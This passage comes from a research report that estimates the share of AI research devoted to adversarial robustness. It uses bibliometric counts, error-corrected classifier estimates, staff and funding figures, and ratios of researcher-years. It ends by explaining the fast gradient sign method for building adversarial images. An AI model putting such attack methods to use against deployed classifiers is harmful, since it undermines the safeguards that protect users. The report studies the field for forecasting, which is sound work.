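Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0241 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 1.5%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes recall is higher than the false-positive rate, meaning the classifier does better than guessing. The estimator works equally well whether keywords or a language model sorts the abstracts.

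The correction can be tiny when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimated the share of AI agent add-ons, called "skills", that had security vulnerabilities. A check of 200 skills gave a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Correcting for these errors moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, a topic with a true share of 1.5% would be measured at about 7%.

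For a rare topic, the corrected share depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table shows this share for the invented example at different assumed false-positive rates, with recall still at 95%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2.0% | 0.4% |

Recall matters much less. Assuming 90% instead of 95% would change the corrected share only from 1.5% to 1.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small, but the denominator here is 0.94, so this is unlikely to be a problem. The numerator is more likely to cause problems because it is a small difference between two small numbers. It can be negative, which would mean that the assumed false-positive rate was too high for that collection or that the share was too small to measure.

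The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this assumption when correcting estimates of how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. Its hand-checked sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so it used the error rates from other pairs for them, an assumption it called plausible but untested.

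For robustness research, the assumption is most likely to fail over time. Suppose the true share rises from 1.5% to 2% while the classifier's recall falls from 95% to 70%, because more papers are about prompt injection. With a false-positive rate of 1% throughout, the measured share would stay at 2.4%. A forecaster would see no growth even though the true share had risen by a third. Anyone measuring a trend should check a separate sample of papers from each period.

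### Measuring the error rates

The direct way to estimate the false-positive rate is to run the method on papers that are not about robustness and count how many it selects, but this needs a large sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 94 negative cases, which was reasonable for its purpose. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain about one error, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 6,000 papers.

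Checking the selected papers takes less work. In the invented example, reading 200 of the 2,410 would estimate precision to within about seven percentage points, or 0.16 points of the final share. The rejected papers still need a check for misses, but a random sample would be inefficient because only 75 of the 97,590 belong. Sampling more heavily from papers that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, would work better.

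Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did something similar for an even rarer category. They estimated that 5,467 of 5,018,079 Texas police reports of car crashes mentioned pregnancy, about one in 900. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced around nine false alarms for every real case. They therefore began with a simple text search, which flagged 6,840 reports. A model then read those and confirmed 5,333. The model also read 499,306 unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of the model's decisions. The final estimate was only 2.5% above the confirmed count, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

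The same approach should work for robustness papers, though probably less well. A broad search for words like "adversarial", "attack" and "jailbreak" would remove most unrelated papers, but the remaining papers would include the difficult cases, such as work on backdoors or generative adversarial networks. The classifier's false-positive rate would be higher on these remaining papers than on machine learning papers in general, so it would have to be measured again after the search.

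For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) filtered 612,495 arXiv papers in several stages to collect defences against adversarial examples. A simple word-based classifier reduced these to just over 10,000, and the language model GPT-4o reduced those to 1,652 possible defence papers. At that stage the researchers accepted a fairly high rate of false positives to avoid missing defences, since people would check the papers later. Checking by hand left 211 papers, and the researchers could get the code to run for only 46. Neither figure counts all defence papers, because the researchers required published code and left out defences that were too similar to others.

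Another way to estimate how many papers were missed is to compare two methods that work differently. Suppose that, after removing false positives, an expert's list has 900 papers for a given year and a citation search has 800, with 720 on both. The list contains 90% of the papers the citation search found. If it also contains 90% of all robustness papers from that year, there are 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 in total, and the two methods together missed 20. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

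In their review of earlier work, Rafe and Das note that two assumptions behind this method often fail: that the sources are independent, and that every case is equally easy to find. Both are doubtful here. An expert and a citation search would both easily find a standard paper on fooling image classifiers, but both might miss a paper on attacking a trading system. The overlap would then be misleadingly large and the estimated total too low.

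A corrected share should come with an interval that reflects both the limited number of papers and the uncertainty about the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a bootstrap, which randomly redrew the papers, recall and false-positive rate 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For a topic as rare as robustness, most of the interval's width may well come from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. If so, checking more papers by hand would narrow the interval more than collecting more papers would.

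## Computing the share and its growth

Robustness's share of AI research is the number of robustness papers divided by the number of AI papers, both counted in the same body of papers. ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard of research published in English, is one of the few sources that has both counts, covering adversarial machine learning and AI as a whole for 2019 to 2024. Adversarial machine learning also includes work on poisoned training data and privacy attacks, so this share is probably too high for adversarial robustness alone.

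### Two counts from one database

Both counts come from the same data release, which matters because an earlier release covered 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that a single update gave every page data for 2019 to 2024 and added the page on adversarial machine learning.

Both counts use a database that, according to ETO's *Documentation*, holds over 280 million articles from journals, conferences and preprint servers. A paper that appears on arXiv and later at a conference should count once, under the earlier year. The database lacks many Chinese journals and any research that companies or armed forces do not publish.

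ETO identifies AI papers with a classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels, the approach that did best in Schoeberl and colleagues' comparison. It built separate classifiers for seven other subjects, such as cybersecurity and language models, but adversarial machine learning is not one of them. It appears to be one of about 700 narrow topics that ETO assigns by comparing papers with Wikipedia. Gelles and Dunham (2024), in *Multi-Label Field Classification for Scientific Documents using Expert and Crowd-sourced Knowledge*, describe how this works:

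1. They took the Wikipedia text on each topic, along with the titles and abstracts of the research it cites.
2. They converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar wording.
3. They did the same for 207 million publications and measured how close each one was to each topic.
4. They discarded a match unless the broader fields above the topic also ranked near the top. A paper can match "differential privacy", for instance, only if computer science is among its two best disciplines and computer security among its three best fields.

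Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, then kept the three highest-scoring topics at each level.

The topic therefore covers roughly what Wikipedia's article on adversarial machine learning covers, including data poisoning and the theft of models through repeated queries. A paper gets this label if adversarial machine learning is among its closest topics, but Gelles and Dunham acknowledge that even the closest narrow topic may not be close. Step 4 is meant to remove such matches, but it can't remove all of them.

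In one test, on computational linguistics papers that people had labelled, the method had 60% precision and 60% recall. That is poor for finding individual papers, but the total can still be accurate, because when precision equals recall, the method wrongly includes as many papers as it misses. Gelles and Dunham give no separate rates for adversarial machine learning, so the errors may not cancel in that field.

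### The share in each country and worldwide

By ETO's count, researchers in China published 459,932 papers on AI from 2019 to 2024, of which 8,984, or 2.0%, were on adversarial machine learning. For the United States, the count was 6,064 out of 261,681, or 2.3%. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that a paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. Adding the two countries' totals would therefore count those papers twice.

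Each country's paper count and its percentage of the worldwide total give a range for that total, because ETO rounds the percentages to whole numbers. China's 8,984 papers were 27% of the total, or between 26.5% and 27.5% before rounding, so the total is between 32,700 and 33,900. The American share of 18% gives a range of 32,800 to 34,700, and India's 12% gives 30,800 to 33,500. Only a total between 32,800 and 33,500 fits all three ranges. The same method gives 1.80 to 1.88 million papers for AI as a whole. Dividing the lowest possible total by the highest possible total for AI, and then the highest by the lowest, gives a worldwide share between 1.75% and 1.85%.

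This is lower than the share in any of the three largest producers. The share is only about 1.5% among all other papers, including those whose authors' country is unknown.

Papers on adversarial machine learning also receive more citations than the average AI paper. In the United States they average 43.3 citations, compared with 33.9 for AI papers overall, and weighting papers by citations would raise the American share from 2.3% to 3.0%. Some of this advantage may come from the papers' age. If American work on the topic has been shrinking while AI research has been growing, its papers are older on average and have had longer to collect citations.

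### How the share changed

ETO also gives the growth in each country's papers from 2019 to 2024, which is enough to calculate how the share changed. If a country published R robustness papers and A papers on AI in 2019, its share was R/A. Five years later both numbers have been multiplied by one plus their growth, and R and A cancel:

share in 2024 / share in 2019 = (1 + robustness growth) / (1 + AI growth)

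American papers on adversarial machine learning fell by 9% while American AI papers grew by 35%, so the topic's share of American AI papers fell by about a third (0.91 / 1.35 = 0.67). China's papers on the topic grew by 105% and its AI papers by 119%, so the share there fell by 6% (2.05 / 2.19 = 0.94). Subtracting one growth rate from the other would give a fall of 14% for China, more than twice the true figure.

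| Country | Adversarial machine learning papers | All AI papers | Share, 2019–2024 | Change in share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 8,984 | 459,932 | 2.0% | −6% |
| United States | 6,064 | 261,681 | 2.3% | −33% |
| India | 3,848 | 186,797 | 2.1% | +59% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 77,219 | 1.8% | −17% |
| South Korea | 930 | 47,772 | 1.9% | −12% |
| Germany | 905 | 66,723 | 1.4% | −39% |
| Canada | 867 | 44,181 | 2.0% | −1% |
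| Japan | 710 | 57,389 | 1.2% | −2% |

India is the only one of the eight where the share rose. Its papers on the topic grew by 395%, from a small base, while its AI papers grew by 212%.

The shares in the table are averages over six years, but a forecaster usually wants the latest level. The growth figures give a rough estimate of it if we assume that each count changed by the same percentage every year. On that assumption, the American share fell from 2.8% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, China's went from 2.0% to 1.9%, and India's rose from 1.5% to 2.4%. For the three countries combined, the share fell by about 9%. The counts surely changed less steadily than this, which affects these levels but not the changes in the table.

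ETO warns that the two most recent years in its database may be materially incomplete, so some 2024 papers may have been missing when it calculated these figures. If the same fraction of papers is missing from both counts used to compute the share, the change in share is still correct. But the 9% fall in American papers may be overstated, because it compares a possibly incomplete year with a complete one.

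### A smaller share of a larger field

China's researchers more than doubled their output on adversarial machine learning, but the topic's share of their work in the field still fell. This can happen even if nobody leaves the topic, as long as another part of the field grows much faster. Language models are the obvious candidate, since the number of papers on them grew by 886% worldwide over the six-year period, with more than 130,000 published in total.

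Suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers in 2019, of which 2,000 are on robustness and 3,000 on language models. Over five years, the number of language-model papers grows by 886%, to 29,580, and every other topic grows by 50%. Robustness now accounts for 3,000 of 175,080 papers, so its share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.7%, even though it grew as fast as every topic except language models.

The growth of other subjects in the Almanac helps to show how far this explains the real figures.

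| Subject | US papers, 2019–2024 | US growth | Chinese papers, 2019–2024 | Chinese growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All AI | 261,681 | 35% | 459,932 | 119% |
| Computer vision | 62,601 | 25% | 201,008 | 101% |
| Cybersecurity | 35,994 | 1% | 47,296 | 40% |
| Large language models | 19,925 | 288% | 37,377 | 691% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 6,064 | −9% | 8,984 | 105% |

In China, adversarial machine learning grew about as fast as computer vision. If we again assume steady growth, Chinese AI papers not about language models grew by about 98%, slightly less than the 105% for adversarial machine learning. The growth in language model papers can therefore account for all of the small fall in adversarial machine learning's share of Chinese AI papers.

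Language-model papers account for much less of the decline in the United States. Excluding them, American AI research grew by about 24%, but adversarial machine learning's share of it still fell by about 27%. This calculation slightly overstates that share, because the numerator still includes papers on attacks on language models. American cybersecurity research barely grew either, so the weakness may extend to security research in general.

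Most of the fall in the American share nonetheless comes from the growth of AI research. If the number of papers on adversarial machine learning had stayed level, the share would still have dropped by 26%.

### Papers under the wrong label

Papers on generative adversarial networks, which also cause problems for keyword searches, are the most likely source of false positives. They share some vocabulary with papers on attacks, so a method based on wording could confuse the two.

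ETO may sometimes count papers on generating images with adversarial networks as adversarial machine learning. It credits Nvidia with only 32 papers on adversarial machine learning, but they average 239 citations, compared with 103 for Nvidia's AI papers in general. Nvidia's researchers wrote some of the best-known papers on generating images with adversarial networks, and one or two of those would be enough to raise the average that much. A very popular paper on attacks could have the same effect, so the evidence is weak.

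If a fifth of the papers were about generative adversarial networks, the worldwide share would drop from 1.8% to 1.4%. If half were, it would drop to 0.9%, but half seems too many. ETO's total is about 5,500 papers a year from all sources, while the search Vassilev reported found about 3,200 a year on arXiv alone. Many papers never appear on arXiv, so ETO's larger total is believable, although the arXiv search may also have included some unrelated papers.

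Contamination could distort the trend more than the level. Image generation moved from generative adversarial networks to diffusion models during this period, so papers on the older method may have become less common. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 American papers in the 2019 count were about generative adversarial networks, and these had halved to 150 by 2024. The total fell by 9%, from 1,000 to 910, so the number of papers on attacks and defences would have risen from 700 to 760. Research on the topic would have grown by 9% instead of shrinking by 9%, but its share of American AI papers would still have fallen by about 20%.

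The topic label probably also misses some recent work. A paper on jailbreaks may be closer to Wikipedia's text on language models or AI safety than to its text on adversarial machine learning. Gelles and Dunham also note that the newest subjects may have no Wikipedia article. In ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, a citation cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models" has a growth rating of 99.97 out of 100, which puts it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters in all of science. The cluster contains at least 1,000 papers from the previous five years.

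A few hundred missed papers could account for the entire American decline. Assuming steady growth, the United States published about 960 papers on adversarial machine learning in 2024, but needed about 1,430 to keep its 2019 share. If the label missed 470 American papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and similar attacks that year, the share did not fall. That many seems possible, because much of the field had moved to language models by then. The fall of a third is therefore better treated as the most pessimistic estimate than as a central one.

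These doubts are easy to test because Aiken and colleagues published each paper's top fields as open data. Anyone could read 200 random papers with the label from 2019 and 200 from 2024, then count how many known jailbreak papers lack it.

### Why AI safety figures are no substitute

Figures for AI safety may be easier to find than figures for robustness. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put AI safety at about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research, with growth of 312%. The country figures for 2019 to 2024 imply 55,000 to 57,500 safety papers, or about 3%.

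Part of this apparent rapid progress in a single year probably comes from changes in the data. In the older release, about 13,500 safety papers, or 30%, had an American author. That number should have risen in the newer release, which replaces 2018 with 2024, when American researchers published far more on safety. Instead, it fell to 11,829. In October 2025, ETO updated its data sources and its method of matching authors to institutions. Either change could have reduced the American count, and both could have affected the worldwide total.

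Even a perfect count of AI safety papers would not measure research on adversarial robustness. ETO's definition of AI safety includes robustness, but also unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment (making a system's goals match human values). The safety count also leaves out some papers on adversarial machine learning (attacks and defences), so it isn't an upper limit on that work. ETO counts 6,772 safety papers from China and 8,984 on adversarial machine learning, so at least 2,212 of the adversarial papers, about a quarter, are outside the safety count. For India, the share is at least 40%.

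Some of this mismatch exists because it is hard to decide which papers count as safety research. Two people who labelled the same 256 papers agreed on 75% of them. ETO's classifier, trained on such labels, had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%. Those rates come from a sample that included papers from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers are rarer in AI research as a whole, so precision there is probably lower, as the previous section explains.

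The trends also differ. By the growth formula, safety's share of American AI papers rose by 23%, while adversarial machine learning's share fell by a third. In China, safety's share more than doubled, while adversarial machine learning's fell by 6%. Someone who used safety papers as a stand-in for robustness papers would wrongly conclude that robustness's share was growing in both countries.

### From 0.3% to 1.8%

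Two of the counts described earlier also give robustness's share of research, and the highest of the three estimates is six times the lowest. The lowest comes from comparing the number of papers in Toner and Acharya's three robustness clusters with the more than 1.9 million papers they found in clusters on AI in general.

| Source | Robustness papers | All papers | Share | Years | What counts as robustness |
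|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 5,640 | 1.9 million | 0.3% | Up to about 2021 | Deliberate attacks and accidental failures, in three clusters |
| 2026 conference study | 298 | 55,794 | 0.5% | 2019–2026 | Robustness work within frontier AI safety |
| ETO | About 33,000 | About 1.84 million | 1.8% | 2019–2024 | Adversarial machine learning, including poisoning and privacy attacks |

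The first and last rows have almost the same number of AI papers, so nearly all of the difference between their shares comes from the number of robustness papers. One reason for the difference is that the cluster study ended before the research on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and its 1.9 million papers include older ones from when adversarial examples were hardly studied. If half of the 1.9 million dated from before 2017, the share since then would be closer to 0.6%.

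The share also depends on the method. Counting by cluster misses robustness papers scattered among papers on other subjects, which a classifier based on wording can find. CSET has measured AI safety research both ways. Toner and Acharya's eight safety clusters held just over 15,000 papers, or 0.8% of the AI papers they found. With the later classifier, the share was about 2%. The definitions and years differ here too, but moving from a few clusters to a classifier tends to raise the share.

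The conference figure is low mainly because the study's safety class probably left out most papers on fooling image classifiers. Adding its papers on red-teaming and safeguards gives 1.4%, not far from ETO's figure, though the two figures cover different kinds of work.

Carlini's list gives a minimum for the share, because it covers only adversarial examples and only arXiv. ETO's database includes arXiv as a source, so nearly all the papers on the list should be among the 1.84 million AI papers. Probably 8,000 to 10,000 of the list's 13,697 papers appeared between 2019 and 2024, which is 0.4% to 0.5% of AI papers. The 0.3% in the first row is therefore too low for recent years.

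About 1% of AI papers is a reasonable working figure for adversarial robustness as defined here. This estimate removes neighbouring topics from the 1.8%. Including the two smaller clusters raised the total in the cluster study by 40%, so the first correction divides 1.8% by 1.4, which gives 1.3%. If a fifth of the remaining papers are about generative adversarial networks, removing them leaves 1.0%. Both corrections are guesses, and adding missed papers on language models would raise the figure. The true share could easily be as low as 0.5%, but it could be above 2% only if the label misses a great deal of work.

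None of these sources counts capability research directly. If half of all AI papers are about improving performance on ordinary inputs and 1% are about adversarial robustness, there are about 50 capability papers for each robustness paper. If the robustness share were 0.5%, there would be 100, and if it were 2%, there would be 25.

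## Moving from papers to people, money and unpublished work

The ratio of about 50 capability papers to each robustness paper is also the ratio of effort only if the average paper takes the same amount of work in both areas and researchers in both publish the same fraction of their work. Neither is likely to be exactly true, and some of the resulting errors make the ratio too high while others make it too low.

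### Why equal counts can hide unequal effort

Two papers on the same problem each add one to a paper count, even if many more people worked on one than the other. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, has a page called *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* on defences that detect and block attacks while a model is in use. It lists *Constitutional Classifiers*, which has 43 authors, and *Rapid Response*, which has five. Author lists also leave people out. The full title of *Constitutional Classifiers* mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming, which is at least a year of full-time work, and some of the people who did it are probably not among the 43.

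Both of these examples are about robustness, so they don't bias the ratio by themselves. But the largest projects, such as developing a new language model, are mostly on the capability side, so paper counts probably overstate robustness's share of staff time.

Paper counts overstate adversarial robustness's share of computing by more. Adversarial training costs more than ordinary training of the same model, but robustness researchers usually attack or defend models that someone else has already paid to train.

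Secrecy affects both robustness and capabilities research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, argue that robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because describing a defence may help people get around it. If so, paper counts understate robustness's share. But companies also have a commercial reason to withhold research that makes their models better. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that competition was one reason. The leading companies probably have more unpublished research on capabilities than on robustness, because they do so much more capabilities research. But the effect on the ratio depends on the fraction of each that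 is withheld, and there is no good measurement of either.

Papers written with AI are the hardest to adjust for. AI tools reduce the work per paper in both fields, so they distort the ratio only if they reduce it more in one. Searching for jailbreaks or breaking a published defence consists largely of writing and running code, which AI agents do well. A capability result may need a large training run, which costs about the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Recent paper counts may therefore overstate robustness's share of research effort, but this is a guess.

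### What the leading companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the leading companies' priorities, and it covers safety as a whole. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which begins in 2023. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a smoothed curve to each company's share of safety items over time.

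Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke shows the shares only as curves, without an overall percentage for any company, and has no separate category for robustness. The differences between companies are uncertain because their 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, as expected with so few items. If half of OpenAI's 59 posts were about safety, the margin of error on that figure would be about 11 percentage points either way, and the margin for a single year would be larger because the posts are spread over ten years.

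Finke calls the link between this measurement and the real quantity of interest dubious. A blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a paper index, and Finke thinks Google DeepMind's share is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time. Anthropic's decline may mean only that its product teams had started to publish more. Readers of the study pointed out that some of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that the search didn't cover, which would make its safety share too low. They also noted that the companies rarely publish work that improves their best language models, which would make all three shares too high.

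Delaney and colleagues do count robustness separately. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the single best-fitting category. Ten papers, or 13%, were on robustness, compared with 31 on better use of human feedback and 19 on interpretability. The robustness category includes unusual inputs that nobody chose maliciously, so fewer than ten may be about attackers. They also searched arXiv only for titles containing particular safety terms, which could have missed some attack papers.

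Those 80 papers don't show what share of the companies' research is on robustness, because Delaney and colleagues didn't count the rest of that research. Strauss and colleagues did, for a different group of institutions. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They selected papers with keywords such as "security" and "robustness", then used a language model to keep only those about safety and reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

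Safety papers made up 15% of company papers on generative AI (383 of 2,540) and 12% of university papers. A table in the study gives 2,157 company papers on "all generative AI", but that total excludes the safety papers, so dividing 383 by it gives 18%, which is too high. Strauss and colleagues prefer to give each institution credit in proportion to its authors, so that a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half a paper. Counted this way, safety made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. This method divides credit fairly between institutions, but it doesn't measure effort, because a paper with 43 authors still counts as one.

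Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities paid more attention to ethics and bias. The comparison is much less informative for robustness, because the closest category, "Privacy and Security", combines adversarial inputs with data poisoning, privacy, surveillance and model theft. Some robustness tests probably went into the testing category instead. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind stands out for its number of papers on privacy and security, which they attribute to the commercial value of secure cloud products. They also found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies rely on filters to protect their chatbots. This supports the suspicion that much practical robustness work is never published.

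Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate. If 13% of safety papers are on robustness and 16% of company papers are on safety, then about 2% of company papers are on robustness. The studies define safety differently and cover different companies, so the estimate is only good enough to compare with a more direct count.

### Robustness papers by company

ETO's figures for individual companies, again for 2019 to 2024, allow such a count. The table covers the ten companies with the most AI papers.

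| Company | Adversarial machine learning papers | All AI papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBM | 120 | 2,673 | 4.5% |
| Tencent | 128 | 3,410 | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3,663 | 3.4% |
| Microsoft | 140 | 4,641 | 3.0% |
| Baidu | 52 | 1,809 | 2.9% |
| Google | 109 | 4,575 | 2.4% |
| Amazon | 50 | 2,456 | 2.0% |
| Nvidia | 32 | 1,614 | 2.0% |
| State Grid (China) | 36 | 1,834 | 2.0% |
| Meta | 32 or fewer | 1,746 | 1.8% or less |

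ETO lists only the ten companies with the most papers on adversarial machine learning. Meta isn't one of them, so it can't have published more than Nvidia, which is last on the list with 32.

Together these companies devoted 2.8% or 2.9% of their AI papers to adversarial machine learning, compared with about 1.8% worldwide. IBM's share is almost twice Google's, a difference too large to be chance. Part of the reason may be that IBM created the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used collection of attacks and defences. These shares, like the worldwide figure, would be lower if they included only papers on robustness.

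Both counts have to cover the same years. *Alphabet (including Google)*, a page in another ETO tool, gives 9,420 AI articles for 2013 to 2023. Dividing Google's 109 papers by that number would halve its share to 1.2%.

These figures contain little information about the companies that matter most for forecasts of advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten on either list. Even the ten companies in the table produced only about 1.5% of the world's AI papers, so a worldwide count mostly measures university research.

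### Counting people

Headcounts avoid the problem of unpublished papers, but the available ones are estimates by outsiders, and most cover safety in general. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These figures come from Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. Mentat objects that Olson never defines safety work.

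Arb Research gives similar figures for five large companies. Its estimates of the share of staff on safety teams range from less than 1% to less than 5%. It lists a Robustness team at OpenAI, work on mitigations at Google DeepMind that includes resistance to jailbreaks, and a Safeguards team at Anthropic, but it doesn't say how many people work on each. Meta's safety staff would be especially hard to count, because the company describes safety as integrated into its capability research.

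The total number of employees is a poor proxy for the number of capability researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the companies' job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had grown over a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If 30% of the 11,000 employees worked in sales, the 373 safety staff would make up 4.8% of the rest. Hiring more salespeople can therefore lower the percentage of staff who work on safety even if no researcher changes jobs.

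The closest figure for robustness itself is Arb Research's estimate that the equivalent of 100 or more full-time people work on safeguards, which include classifiers and monitors that block jailbreaks, prompt injections and other harmful behaviour. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 20 people work on the related topic of defences against data poisoning. These numbers are rough because it spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The safeguards estimate includes some monitoring unrelated to attackers and leaves out people who train models to resist attacks.

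If robustness accounted for 13% of safety staff, as it does of safety papers, the four companies in Olson's count would have about 47 people working on it. The estimate of 100 or more people for safeguards alone suggests that paper counts understate the work, as Delaney and colleagues expected. The evidence is weak, because some of the 100 may work elsewhere.

AI agents make all of these numbers harder to interpret, and Arb Research states that its staff percentages don't count them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's stock market filing, describes the company's core plan as having AI improve AI. If agents do a growing share of capability research, the effort will appear in spending on computing while the number of employees hardly changes.

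### Counting money

There is no published total for robustness spending, either worldwide or at any leading AI company. The clearest dedicated budget is for a past programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to develop defences against adversarial examples and poisoned data, and budgeted about $10 million for it in the 2024 fiscal year.

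More recent funding is larger but less specific to robustness. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced $40 million for technical AI safety research, with no separate amount for robustness. Over several years, investors have put about $219 million into four AI security startups (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera), but that money also pays for sales and ordinary product development.

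AI companies spend far more, although not purely on capability research. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most costs such as the computing for its Gemini models. That is roughly 160 times GARD's budget for the year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing. Those commitments cover more than one year, and much of the computing will serve customers.

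If each of the 100 people in Arb Research's safeguards estimate cost $1 million a year to employ, the total would be $100 million, about 6% of Google DeepMind's £1.3 billion in spending. The percentage for the whole industry must be much lower, because the 100 people work at many organisations, while the £1.3 billion covers only one and leaves out most of its computing costs.

### Converting papers to researcher-years

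A researcher-year is one person working full time for a year. Papers can be converted to researcher-years with a simple formula:

researcher-years = papers × authors per paper × years per author / fraction of work published

ETO's data for 2019 to 2024 includes 1.84 million AI papers, or about 300,000 a year. If 1% are on adversarial robustness and half are on capabilities, that is 3,000 robustness papers and 150,000 capabilities papers a year. Suppose each paper has four authors who each spend a month and a half on it, or half a researcher-year in total, and that 80% of the work in each area leads to a paper. Robustness research then takes 3,000 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 1,900 researcher-years, and capabilities research takes about 94,000. The ratio is still 50 because the assumptions are the same for both areas. The table shows what happens when the assumptions differ.

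| Assumptions | Robustness | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same work per paper, 80% published on both sides | 1,900 | 94,000 | 50 |
| Only 50% of robustness work published | 3,000 | 94,000 | 31 |
| Capability papers take 50% more work | 1,900 | 141,000 | 75 |
| Only 50% of capability work published | 1,900 | 150,000 | 80 |
| Capability papers take twice the work, and only 50% of it is published | 1,900 | 300,000 | 160 |

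The totals depend heavily on the assumed half-year per paper, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is wrong by the same factor for robustness and capabilities papers, the ratio of the two totals stays the same.

These ratios all start from 50 capability papers per robustness paper. That figure could be anywhere from 25 to 100, so the full range is about 16 to 320, but the true ratio would be near either end only if several estimates were wrong in the same direction. A worldwide ratio between 50 and 80 seems most likely, because most of the papers come from universities, where a paper on a new attack probably takes about as much work as one on a new training method.

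Unpublished work at the leading companies hardly affects this worldwide ratio. Suppose half of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count do capability research, 100 people do robustness research, and none of them publish. Adding them to the first row gives 99,500 researcher-years for capability and 2,000 for robustness, and the ratio is still about 50.

For the leading companies alone, comparing staff directly is better than starting from papers. If 5,500 people work on capabilities and 100 on robustness, the ratio is 55. It would be 22 with 250 people on robustness and 110 with 50. The similarity to the worldwide figure is partly luck, since both staff numbers are guesses. A ratio of computing budgets would probably be much higher, but the companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate it.

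## Whether the feasibility of known attacks explains the gap

Worldwide, capability research probably receives 50 to 80 times as much work as adversarial robustness. One possible reason is that published attacks don't matter much outside the laboratory. That depends on whether they are feasible, meaning they work under real conditions, and accessible, meaning people without special skill, money or access to the model can carry them out. Most burglars, for example, would rather break a window than pick a good lock, which is feasible but takes skill that few of them have.

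### How the textbook attack works

The researchers who altered the panda picture called their attack the fast gradient sign method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives it as a short formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered picture, and ε is the size of the change to each value. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

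A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "cat". To lower the score of a cat picture, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way. With n values and an average weight size of m, the total shift is:

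shift = ε × m × n

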